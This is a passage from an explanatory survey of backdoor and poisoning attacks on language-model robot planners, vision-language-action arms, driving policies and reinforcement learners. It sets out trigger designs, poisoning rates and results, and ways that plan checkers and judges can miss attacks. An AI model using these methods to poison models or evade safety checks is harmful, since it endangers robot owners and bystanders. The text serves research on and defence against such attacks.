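Testing every word and every object could still miss a backdoor that depends on what the robot has just done. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) used a short sequence of the robot's past movements as the trigger. Their simulated four-legged robots had to find a way out of a room, and a language model chose each movement based on a summary of the sensor readings and a list of recent actions.

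Here the attacker sells access to a robot controller built on someone else's language model and writes a malicious rule into the hidden instructions sent with every request. The model follows the rule because it is designed to follow instructions. The attack involves no training, so strictly speaking it isn't a backdoor of the kind the other studies describe.

With the trigger, the robot failed to leave the room in 269 of 270 runs. In the other run, it started so close to the door that it left before the researchers activated the attack. Without the trigger, it left within the four-minute limit in 240 of 270 runs. The attack only made the robot stop, and the researchers inserted the trigger sequence into its action history by hand. The study shows that three large open models reliably follow such a rule, but not how often a robot would make those movements by itself. If it made them often,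 the owner would notice, but if it almost never did, the attacker would have to find a way to cause them.

This kind of backdoor should be easier to find than one in a model's weights, because it's a sentence in plain language. The owner can't see it, but the company hosting the model can. Obidov and colleagues suggest two defences, though they haven't tested either. One is for hosts to scan instructions for suspicious conditional rules. The other is to clear the robot's action history from time to time, which would stop a long trigger sequence from building up but could make the robot worse at long tasks.

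In *StepTrigger*, Zhang and colleagues trained a related trigger into a planner's weights. The trigger is the pattern of pressure on the robot's feet as it crosses a patch of small stones. The poisoned planner chose the attacker's target in 76% of triggered test cases, behaved normally in 99% of clean ones, and ignored 92.5% of other bumps and knocks. These figures come from testing the planner's answers to prepared inputs, so they don't measure how often the robot would have reached the person. The attack still shows that checking a planner's text and image inputs isn't enough if the planner also receives other sensor data.

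### Reading the plan before the robot moves

All of these attacks work through the planner's output, so a defender can check that output without knowing the trigger or how the model was poisoned. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) compares this check to a separation of privileges, in which one component proposes an action and another has the authority to allow it.

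One family of checkers uses formal logic. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a system called RoboGuard has a language model translate general safety rules into precise ones for the current scene, and a program then checks the plan against them. The rules are in linear temporal logic, which can express what must hold at every step or in what order things must happen. A simple rule might be

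$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{holding a knife} \wedge \text{near a person})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". If the plan breaks the rule, the program will find the step that breaks it, provided that its description of the scene is right. But the rule would allow BEAT's robot to leave a knife on an empty sofa, because no one is nearby at the time. Somebody would have to think of a rule about sofas, and then one about beds. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* identifies this difficulty of writing complete rules as the main bottleneck.

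PROTEA, from the same group as MuTRAP, replaces the rules with a second language model that judges whether a plan is harmful. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. It then goes through the plan one step at a time, giving the judge the step, the current state of the room and the steps so far. If the judge accepts the step, another call to the model predicts how the room will change, and PROTEA stores the result for the next step. By tracking these changes, PROTEA could connect the bleach to the coffee, but it needs two model calls per step, or 40 for a plan of 20 steps.

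To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviours, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave, into 750 harmless household plans. In the hardest cases, five or more innocent steps separated the harmful ones. They compared it with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. The table gives the share of harmful plans each method detected and the share of its alarms that were correct.

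| Judge | Detected, whole plan | Alarms correct, whole plan | Detected, PROTEA | Alarms correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

PROTEA's extra work made these three judges less accurate. They detected about the same number of harmful plans but raised many more false alarms, because a single step can look harmful out of context. For example, they flagged a robot for walking towards a bin before it had thrown anything away. PROTEA did help three weaker judges, which detected only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when they were given the whole plan at once.

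False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in this test, since nearly all real plans are harmless. If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's whole-plan figures imply that it wrongly stops about 7% of harmless plans. At that rate, if one plan in a thousand were harmful in daily use, the owner would get about 76 false alarms for every harmful plan the checker caught, and would probably turn it off.

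The harmful plans in this test didn't come from a backdoored planner. MuTRAP's plan to cut a hand is obviously harmful, so a judge that can spot a fork in a microwave would probably catch it, but the study didn't test this. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the description of the room is accurate. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that a judge may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model or the same source of information about the world. If a buyer uses one downloaded model for both jobs, a backdoor in that model may affect both the planner and the judge.

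Some attacks also leave a checker very little to inspect. BEAT's planner chooses one action at a time, so there is no complete plan to check when the robot starts moving, and picking up a knife is normal in a kitchen. In *Silent Sabotage* the malicious command is "stop", which is usually the safest command a robot has. Other planners write a program instead of a list of actions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attack in which a trigger word makes the planner write malicious code that runs only when the camera sees a certain object. A checker would have to examine what the program could do in every situation the robot might encounter.

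A plan can also serve the attacker without harming anyone, as when a delivery robot carefully carries a parcel to the wrong address. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore adds a second check on whether anyone with authority asked for the action. It rejected every unauthorised action in its first experiments, but these were small and did not involve a simulated robot.

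## What can a backdoor make a robot arm do?

A VLA doesn't output a plan to check, so researchers find out what its backdoor does by running the policy and watching the arm. They have trained backdoors that make an arm fail its task, make one wrong movement at a chosen moment, pursue a different goal, or carry out a long task chosen by the attacker. Attacks with more precise aims work less often.

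Most of the tests use LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the robot puts a named item in a basket. The Spatial suite changes where things are, and the Goal suite changes what the robot should do in the same scene. The Long suite, also known as LIBERO-10, has tasks with several stages, such as putting two items in the basket.

### Making the task fail

In *BadVLA* (published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025), the attacker is a dishonest training service. It can change the training data and procedure, but not the model's design or anything on the robot.

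The attack starts with the features, the list of numbers that the visual encoder produces from an image. Normally, a small patch in the corner of an image barely changes its features because the patch is irrelevant to the task. The attacker retrains the encoder so that ordinary images keep their old features but images with the trigger get very different ones. The rest of the model then learns from ordinary images only.

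The study measured this change with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For the same image with and without the trigger, the similarity fell from 0.98 (about 11 degrees apart) before the attack to 0.21 (about 78 degrees) after it.

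The rest of the model has never received features like these, so it produces movements that nobody chose. In an example from *TMT*, the robot should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket but moves away from both. In the paths plotted in *BadVLA*, the arm starts normally but drifts further from its route with each step until it misses the object.

A backdoored OpenVLA with a white patch as its trigger completed 95.0% to 96.7% of its tasks, depending on the suite, when the patch was absent, and none when it was present. An unpoisoned model completed 95.0% to 98.3%. Using a red mug or a red stick as the trigger gave nearly the same result, with at most 5% of triggered runs succeeding in any suite. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 runs per suite.

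*BadVLA* also tests an unpoisoned policy with the mug in view, a check that the Lego study in the chapter before last showed to be necessary. That policy still completed 93% to 97% of its tasks, so the mug didn't cause the failures by distracting the robot.

The attack's average score was between 96% and 98%, depending on the trigger. The score counts only task failures, and the attacker can't choose how the task fails.

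In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on three models, and the triggered failure rate averaged 98% or more. That rate can be misleading for a weak model such as SpatialVLA, one of the three, because a weak model may fail even without the trigger. With no trigger present, versions of SpatialVLA with a different backdoor completed only 14% to 23% of the tasks in the Long suite.

The evidence conflicts on whether this backdoor survives fine-tuning. In *BadVLA*'s test, the attack still scored between 71% and 100% after fine-tuning the policy on clean data from a different suite. In *Inject Once Survive Later*'s test, the same attack scored only 31.7%. One possible reason is that the tests retrained different parts of the model, which would matter because this backdoor sits mainly in the encoder.

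The researchers also tried a simpler attack that needs no control of the training. They mixed in demonstrations that paired the trigger with random movements. The attack failed because the resulting policies couldn't do any task, even without the trigger. Later attacks that paired the trigger with one consistent behaviour worked, so shared datasets remain a concern.

### Opening the gripper

A robot arm can do serious harm just by opening its gripper, for example if it is holding a pan of hot oil. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to open the robot's gripper within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. Their attacker only adds demonstrations to the data that a buyer uses for fine-tuning, and has no access to the model or the training code.

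The researchers used 432 clean demonstrations from LIBERO's Spatial suite. As a visual trigger, they added a coloured mark to the camera image at the moment the robot lifted an object off the table. They also tried adding a word to the instruction. For each condition, they trained three policies and ran each 200 times.

| Share of episodes poisoned | Gripper opened in time, visible mark | Gripper opened in time, word |
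|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% |

The smallest share, 0.31%, is one or two episodes out of 432. Without the trigger, the policies poisoned with the mark succeeded about 99% as often as clean ones, so their owner would have had no reason to suspect them.

The averages for the word conceal large differences between policies. At 1.25%, the standard deviation across the three policies was 57 percentage points. Three scores between 0 and 100 can vary that much only if two are close to 100 and the other is close to zero. By the same reasoning, at 0.31% one policy learned the word and two did not. When the data is barely sufficient for learning a backdoor, a policy seems to learn it fully or hardly at all, depending on chance in training. This is a reason for caution about studies that train only one policy per dataset, as the Lego study did.

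A gripper opens in almost every task, so a backdoor tied to that movement can carry over to tasks that the attacker never poisoned. When Xu and colleagues ran the policies on the Goal suite without further training, the mark made the gripper open in 96% of the 134 runs in which the robot lifted something, while the word did so in less than 1% of 138 such runs.

Changing the mark's shape, size or transparency made no difference, but moving it from the corner of the image to the centre cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0.5% in the policy that had learned the mark alone. That policy had learned the mark's position as well as its appearance.

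This matters on a real robot, where an object's place in the image changes as the robot moves. Xu and colleagues tested the attack on a Franka arm, a seven-jointed arm common in laboratories, with π0-fast as the policy and a blue cube on the table as the trigger. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. They attribute the drop to the moving viewpoint. This explanation fits the simulation results, but the model and the trigger had also changed.

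The attacker also lost some control over timing. In simulation, the mark appeared at the worst moment, but a cube sitting on a table can't be timed that way. To reproduce the simulated attack, someone would have to tamper with the camera feed or put something in front of the camera just as the robot lifted its load.

*AttackVLA* reports the same 20% over 200 trials for this attack, which it calls by its earlier name, TabVLA. This shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because the two papers are probably reporting one experiment. The tasks are the same, and all six people who wrote *DropVLA* also worked on *AttackVLA*.

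### Picking up something else

An attacker might want the robot to do something that benefits the attacker, such as fetching the wrong item. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called GoBA. It needs only poisoned demonstrations, which people recorded by steering a simulated arm by hand with an extra object in the scene. In the main test, that object was a box with a toxic-substance label, and the arm picked it up and put it down on the right side of the table, whatever the instruction said.

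They sorted what the arm did in triggered runs into three levels. At the first, the arm does nothing, meaning that the gripper touches no object at all. At the second it tries, by touching the attacker's object but failing to grip it or to put it in the right place. At the third it succeeds. These are the averages over the four LIBERO suites, with 10% of the demonstrations poisoned:

| Model | Does nothing | Tries | Succeeds | User's task fails |
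|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| OpenVLA | 2.5% | 37.2% | 58.4% | 98.9% |

The often-quoted 97% is for π0 alone. OpenVLA did what the attacker wanted in fewer than three-fifths of runs, but only the three levels show this. The two models look equally compromised in the last column, and *BadVLA*'s formula would also give the attack on OpenVLA 99.6%.

Much of that gap is probably because OpenVLA handles objects less reliably than π0. It is worse at ordinary tasks too. With no trigger present, the poisoned OpenVLA completed 79.6% of its tasks and the poisoned π0 completed 94.9%, both slightly more than their unpoisoned versions. So in most of the runs that fell short, the backdoor did make the arm reach for the box, but the arm then mishandled it.

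Zhou and colleagues then varied the trigger object, using OpenVLA and the Object suite. Success depended heavily on how easy the object was to grip. With a knife, which their human operators had also found the hardest to pick up, the arm succeeded in only 25.6% of runs but tried and failed in another 59.0%. The low success rate is not very reassuring, because an arm that repeatedly grabs and drops a knife may be more dangerous than one that moves it smoothly.

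The packaging also affected success, which ranged from 62% to 77% for the same packet of cookies in different colours and patterns. Size had little effect, which the researchers had not expected. Success stayed between 48% and 55% as the packet varied from a thousandth of its normal volume (a tenth of its length) to more than three times its normal volume. In this test the arm had to move the usual item to a new place, so the difficulty of gripping a tiny packet wouldn't affect the result.

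For someone testing a policy, it matters more that most of these backdoors needed a specific object to set them off. Packets of a different size from the one used in training generally did not work, with one exception, and plain-coloured packets did not set off backdoors trained on a different colour. The knife in *BEAT* worked in rooms where the planner had never seen it, so a backdoor can require a specific object and still work in new places. A tester who uses the right kind of object in the wrong size or colour could see nothing unusual.

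Adding extra copies of the trigger made the attack less reliable but did not make the arm safe. With three packets on the table, the arm completed the attacker's task in 27% of runs, compared with 62% for one packet, but it still failed the user's task in 95.5% of runs. In some runs it picked up the right packet and then stopped moving, perhaps because another packet was still visible where the first had been.

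One poisoned demonstration per task, or 2% of the data, was enough for the arm to achieve the attacker's goal in 66.5% of runs. When the researchers poisoned only half of the tasks, with one demonstration each, the backdoor worked only in those tasks. A changed goal therefore seems to spread less easily between tasks than a single movement such as opening the gripper. All of GoBA's results come from simulation.

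### Carrying out the attacker's task

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues compared existing attacks and found that none made a robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. They then built BackdoorVLA, which does, again by poisoning a small share of the demonstrations. Its trigger is a word in the instruction combined with an object in the scene. For each task, they randomly picked another recorded sequence from the benchmark as the attacker's target. A triggered run counted as a success only if the arm reproduced that sequence.

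The average success rate was about 75% on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast. (The paper's introduction gives 43% for π0-fast, but only 48% is consistent with the paper's overall average of 58.4%.) The benchmark ran several attacks on the same models and suites, so it allows a fairer comparison of the attacks' aims than studies with different set-ups.

| Model | Task fails (object as trigger) | Gripper forced open (visible mark) | Attacker's sequence (object) | Attacker's sequence (word and object) |
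|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98.1% | 97.0% | 50.4% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 98.3% | 73.8% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast | 98.7% | 94.0% | 41.5% | 48.2% |

Part of the fall occurs because a single mistake can make a task fail, whereas a sequence has to go right at every stage. Suppose the arm has to reach the right object, grip it, carry it and put it down, and succeeds at each stage 85% of the time. It will complete all four stages in 0.85⁴, or about 52%, of runs, even if the backdoor activates every time.

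This kind of attack also can't make a robot much more skilful than it already is. With the combined trigger's backdoor, SpatialVLA completed 19% of the user's tasks in the Long suite and 21% of the attacker's. This limit will matter less as policies improve, because a more skilful robot is more useful to an attacker as well as to its owner.

A policy's skill doesn't fully explain how often it completes the attacker's tasks, however. OpenVLA completed 77% of the user's tasks in the Long suite but only 19% of the attacker's. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the tasks, which a small number of poisoned demonstrations couldn't cover, and more poisoned data did raise the attacker's success rate to 49%. Neither explanation fits π0-fast in the Goal suite, where it completed 74% of the user's tasks but only 10% of the attacker's.

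The same team tried BackdoorVLA on a Franka arm with π0-fast. The user's task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained two backdoored policies with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. When triggered, one was meant to put fried chicken in a bin and the other to put it on the plate. Over 200 trials, the arm did what the attacker wanted in 50% of triggered runs and completed the user's task in 60% of runs without the trigger.

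So the arm was nearly as good at the attacker's task as at its own. The result is more worrying than the 50% figure sounds, because a real arm carried out a complete task that nobody had asked for. But few people would install an arm that fails to put a cup on a plate 40% of the time, and the experiment covered one table, one normal task and two targets.

### Errors that add up

π0 generates its continuous movements by a method called flow matching. The model starts with a chunk of random numbers and gradually turns it into a chunk of movements, following

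$$\frac{dA}{d\tau}=v_\theta(A,o,\tau)$$

Here $A$ is the unfinished chunk, $o$ is what the robot senses and its instruction, and $\tau$ runs from 0, when the chunk is pure noise, to 1, when it is ready to use. The learned function $v_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the chunk at each value of $\tau$. A backdoor can alter that direction when the trigger is in view, so the same process produces a different movement.

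An, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on π0 in *FlowHijack*. Their attacker has full access to the model, fine-tunes it and publishes the result as an improved version. The triggers are everyday conditions, such as an upside-down cup or a certain background detail. The robot failed its task in 58% to 100% of triggered runs, depending on the suite and the trigger. Without a trigger, the success rate was usually within about 3.5 percentage points of the original model's, though it fell by 6 points in one case.

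In the Goal suite, the robot failed every time the cup was upside down, but in only about 10% of runs when the same cup was upright or on its side. A tester could therefore have the right cup on the table and still miss the backdoor. *BadVLA*'s method, adapted to the same model, had almost no effect with this trigger, probably because a visual encoder learns to represent a cup in much the same way whatever its orientation.

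One version of the attack sends the arm to a fixed posture. Another adds a small offset, so that the arm goes through the right motions and just misses the object. Small offsets can be enough because many policies describe each movement as a change from the current position. If $e_k$ is the error in step $k$, the gripper's total error after $K$ steps is

$$E_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k$$

Suppose the policy predicts a chunk of 20 movements, each with an error of 1 mm in the same direction. Each error is too small to notice, but by the end of the chunk the gripper is 20 mm from where it should be, and the policy has received no new observation of the scene since the chunk began. At 25 movements a second, the chunk takes 0.8 seconds. An error of 20 mm is enough to make the gripper miss a handle or close on a finger beside it.

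Ordinary mistakes are less harmful because they partly cancel out. If each error were equally likely to be 1 mm to the left or 1 mm to the right, the typical total error after 20 steps would be $\sqrt{20}$ mm, or about 4.5 mm. A clean policy would also correct the error at the next image. A backdoored policy may add another 20 mm if the trigger is still in view, so shorter chunks alone don't solve the problem.

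*SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, presents an attack that exploits this weakness. Its gradual deviations can escape checks that examine one movement at a time.

### What someone has to control at the time

The VLA safety survey by Li and colleagues sorts triggers into words, pixels, physical objects and the robot's own state. These types differ in who could supply them while the robot is working and in how easily they could appear by accident.

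| Trigger | What someone has to control | Could it happen by accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The typed or spoken instruction | Yes, if people use the word in ordinary requests |
| Patch in the image | The camera feed, or a mark in the right part of the view | Unlikely |
| Object | Something within the robot's view | Yes, if the object is common |
| State of an object | How something in view is standing, such as a cup | Yes |
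| Starting posture | The arm's joints just before the task | Possibly, after maintenance or a restart |

As in *Silent Sabotage*, a common trigger needs nobody to supply it, but it also makes early discovery more likely.

Studies differ on whether words or visual cues make better triggers. In *AttackVLA*, BackdoorVLA succeeded in an average of 67% of triggered runs with a word alone, 46% with an object alone and 58% with both. Li and colleagues think using both worked less well than the word alone because the two cues interfere with each other during training. In *DropVLA*, Xu and colleagues found words less reliable than visual triggers. An and colleagues decided against word triggers because VLAs seemed to attend more to images.

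Differences in poisoning rate and visual trigger help reconcile the results of *DropVLA* and *AttackVLA*. In *DropVLA*, trigger words failed only when very little of the data was poisoned, and they worked every time at 5%. Its visual trigger was a mark in a fixed position on the image, which is much easier to learn than an object that a moving camera sees from different angles. *AttackVLA* used a physical object and poisoned about as much of the data as *DropVLA* did at its highest setting. A defender who only filtered instructions or only screened images would therefore leave a large gap.

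A backdoor's trigger can be the arm's starting posture, so nothing unusual has to appear on camera. In *State Backdoor*, the attacker poisons the buyer's fine-tuning data without knowing which model the buyer will train. Later, posing as a maintenance technician, the attacker sets the arm's joints slightly off their usual position before it starts work. The change has to be large enough for a policy to learn but too subtle for a person to notice.

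The researchers tested this on an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm, with five policies, including SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA. They ran 100 trials per task on five tasks: putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. The attack succeeded in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials with the trigger, and poisoning lowered the policies' success rate without the trigger by at most 3.7 percentage points. In the same tests, their versions of two attacks with visual triggers succeeded 36% to 76% of the time.

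The study attributes the difference to the stability of joint readings. Light, viewpoint and background change how an object looks to a camera, but a posture produces the same joint readings in any room. Results from LIBERO support this explanation. Its simulated images are much more uniform, and the posture had no clear advantage over visual triggers there.

These success rates, however, may include failures that the backdoor didn't cause. The attack was meant only to make the task fail, and some unpoisoned policies might also fail when started from the same odd posture. *State Backdoor* doesn't report how often that happens. In the simulated Long suite, a small policy called ACT failed in about 52% of runs without the trigger, and the reported attack success rate with the trigger was 46%. If that rate counts failed tasks, as the study defines it, the trigger didn't increase failures.

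On the real arm, the gap is far too wide for this to explain all of it. The poisoned π0, for example, completed 94% to 97% of its tasks from a normal start and failed in 94% to 96% of trials from the triggered start. As a simple precaution, an owner could have the robot return to a known posture and check its joint readings before every task. The study didn't test this, and a technician who can also change the joint calibration might get around it.

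Dataset owners could use the same technique legitimately, to prove that someone else has trained on their robot demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. The researchers planted a posture in a dataset as a hidden watermark, so that a policy trained on the data would behave in a set way when it started from that posture. Given a policy and a list of candidate postures, they identified the right one 97.3% of the time. But the watermark is itself a backdoor, and a company that bought the dataset would be installing that backdoor in every robot it trained on the data.

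## Are driving systems and trial-and-error learners exposed too?

The robot arms in the last chapter learned by copying demonstrations. Many policies for driving, walking and game-playing learn by trial and error instead, which is known as reinforcement learning. The policy takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible:

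$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. An attacker who can access the training process can tamper with observations, actions or rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings with rewards attached, so the attacker only needs to tamper with the recordings.

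### How a false reward creates a backdoor

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle and can either brake or accelerate. The attacker changes the rewards only in situations that contain the trigger.

| Situation | Reward for braking | Reward for accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | +1 | −1 |
| Trigger, true reward | +1 | −1 |
| Trigger, attacker's reward | −1 | +1 |

If the trigger appears in 1% of training situations, a policy that always brakes earns an average reward of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. A policy that accelerates when the trigger appears and brakes otherwise earns 1. The backdoored policy therefore maximizes the training reward, so better training brings the car closer to it. In a longer task, the false reward also has to outweigh any later reward lost by taking the wrong action.

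In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) gave one of the earliest demonstrations that trial-and-error learners can be backdoored, using Atari video games. They altered as little as 0.025% of the training data, which would be 10,000 steps in a run of 40 million, and did not change the rewards for normal inputs. The agents played almost as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared. *BehaviorGuard*, a study of defences by Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), later repeated the attack. Its backdoored agent averaged 445 points at Breakout without the trigger and 33 with it.

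The trigger in attacks like this is typically a small patch of pixels in a corner of the screen. The attacker has to insert it into the agent's image input, which is easy in a video game but hard in a moving car.

### Triggers that belong to the scene

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, removed the need to alter the agent's view. Unlike a grey patch painted over the corner of a game screen, an in-distribution trigger is a pattern that the environment can produce by itself, such as an unusual but possible arrangement of ordinary objects.

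Ashcraft and Karra tested the idea in a grid world in which the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger was a line of lava squares that met the main lava river to form a cross or a T. Whenever the agent saw that shape in training, it earned a reward only for stepping into the lava that formed the shape. The trained agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the shape and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it. They expected such triggers to be harder to detect, because many detectors look for anomalous inputs, but they didn't test this.

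*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used another agent's behaviour as the trigger. The agents were simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that competed in pairs, for example by racing to opposite finish lines. The backdoor activated when the opponent stood still for a short time. The attacker trained one policy to win and another to lose quickly, then trained a single network to imitate the winning policy until the trigger appeared and the losing policy afterwards. The network had a memory, so it could keep losing after the opponent started moving again.

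Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the agents on normal matches. The table gives the backdoored agent's results.

| Game | Wins, without → with trigger | Losses, without → with trigger | Wins with trigger after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 45.0% → 73.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 52.2% → 20.8% | 5.0% |
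| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 22.5% |

When triggered, the backdoored agent won less often in every game. In the humanoid race it also lost less often, because 69% of the triggered matches ended in a tie. Retraining helped in three games and made results slightly worse in the humanoid race. Like the clean examples in the language-model studies, normal matches seldom contain the trigger.

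Later attacks have made triggers harder to spot and targeted a wider range of systems. Yu and colleagues describe triggers spread over several observations, sparser poisoning, and poisoned offline datasets. They also describe attacks on cooperating teams, in which one backdoored agent can make the others perform worse. In one of their team tests, the trigger cut the win rate from 99.1% to 21.9%.

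### Other cars as the trigger

A driving policy constantly monitors other vehicles, so an attacker could trigger a backdoor just by driving nearby. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, September 2025) tested this in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The policies it tested output steering and throttle directly, whereas the language-model planners in BALD chose from a short list of driving decisions.

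The attacker works for an outside company that labels driving data, and can change the recorded actions and rewards but doesn't know how the developer will train the policy. Later, when two cars the attacker controls perform a manoeuvre, such as passing the victim's car on both sides at the same time, the victim's car suddenly turns left or brakes. The attacker's cars don't need to hit anything or drive aggressively.

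Describing such a manoeuvre precisely is difficult, because it depends on where two cars are and when. Chen and colleagues used temporal logic, the family of formal languages behind the planner rules described earlier. This version adds time windows and the operator $\mathbf{F}$, which means "at some point". A simplified rule for the double pass is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}(\text{car 1 is ahead on the left}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}(\text{car 2 is ahead on the right})$$

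where $[t_1,t_2]$ is a short time window. Software can score a simulated drive against the rule. A positive score means that the cars performed the manoeuvre, and a negative one shows how far they were from doing so. The researchers generated drives with many starting positions and speeds, and used those with positive scores as triggers.

Drives with clearly negative scores were useful too. A policy trained only on normal and triggered drives tended to react when a single car passed, because that looks much like a double pass. Chen and colleagues therefore added near misses in which the victim kept driving correctly. This cut the policy's failure rate in near-miss tests from 78–100% to 13% or less. A backdoor without this extra training would probably be noticed the first time the car drove on a busy road. The paired scenes in *BEAT*, identical except for the trigger object, served the same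 purpose for household planners.

The researchers tried five kinds of driving policy, with 10% of the data poisoned in the main tests. The table shows how often each poisoned policy failed to reach its destination safely, without and with the trigger.

| Policy | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, which copies recorded driving | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
| BCQ, which seeks reward but stays close to the recorded actions | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
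| Coptidice, which learns cautious estimates of reward | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| BC-safe, which copies only drives with a low safety cost | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| CDT, which trains with a safety limit | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

Coptidice drove best of the three standard policies and was also the most reliably hijacked. On the hard map, the trigger pulled BC further off a clean policy's path but didn't make it fail more often. BC-safe's filter let the poisoned recordings through because they had low safety costs and looked like good driving.

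Some of these failures may have been caused by the traffic itself rather than the backdoor. The results for unpoisoned policies come from drives without the trigger, so they don't show how often two cars passing at once would confuse a clean policy. Similar traffic caused few failures in the near-miss tests, which suggests that such confusion would be rare.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often their manoeuvres occur in recordings of real American traffic. The double pass made up 0.13% of passing events, or about one in 770, which they consider rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden. But a car passed 50 times an hour would be double-passed about once every 15 hours, so a small test fleet would probably trigger the backdoor within days. To find the backdoor, the testers would still have to connect an unexplained swerve with the two cars that had just passed.

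Smoothing out sudden changes in the recorded actions before training reduced failures caused by the braking attack from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but failures caused by the left-turn attack stayed at 100%. A training method that limits the influence of any one example prevented neither attack.

### A rider who disappears from the forecast

Some driving systems use a world model, which predicts what the camera will see next, and a separate planner that chooses a path based on that prediction. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, June 2026) showed that an attacker can make the planner choose a dangerous path by poisoning only the world model.

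Researchers edited short clips from real drives, each with four frames for the model to observe and four for it to predict. In the poisoned clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the observed frames but left the later frames, which had no rider, unchanged. The model therefore learned that this rider vanishes and leaves a clear road. They then trained the planner on only clean driving data.

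With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. In 90.3% of tests, the planner kept going when it should have slowed or given way, and both errors occurred together in 86.2%. A model trained only on clean clips made both errors in 12.5% of tests. Almost all of these percentages are multiples of one-eightieth, which suggests about 80 test clips.

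The poisoned model did slightly better than the clean one on standard measures of video quality and path prediction, so ordinary validation would have missed the poisoning. An audit of the planner's training data would also have found nothing wrong, because the planner was responding correctly to a false forecast.

Objects similar to the yellow rider sometimes triggered the backdoor too. A rider in blue caused both errors in 24.6% of tests, and a yellow bicycle caused both in 31.4%. A developer who tested many kinds of cyclist might notice a problem without finding the exact trigger.

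These tests used recorded clips, so the planner's choices couldn't change what happened next or cause a crash. In a real drive, the system would make new forecasts from new images many times before reaching the rider. It might recover, but the backdoor could also erase the rider from every forecast. Shuai and colleagues tested one system with one front camera. A car with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, might detect the rider without the camera.

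### Agents trained with a safety limit

Developers can build caution into reinforcement learning by adding a second number, the cost, which rises whenever the agent does something unsafe. The agent then has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost. This protects against recklessness that the agent would otherwise learn from its rewards, but not against a dishonest trainer. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, trained simulated robots to imitate a careful policy in normal conditions and a reckless one when they saw the trigger. The robots had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and the trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases.

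In a typical case, a simulated robot called Point had an average cost of 22.6 in normal conditions, under the limit of 25, and 45.9 when the vases were in the trigger arrangement. Its average reward rose from 15.9 to 21.7, because cutting through hazards is a quicker way to the goal, so an owner who tracked only task performance would have seen an improvement. A clean robot trained with the same safety method had nearly the same cost in both conditions, at 26.2 and 26.3, which suggests that the trigger arrangement didn't make the vases harder to avoid.

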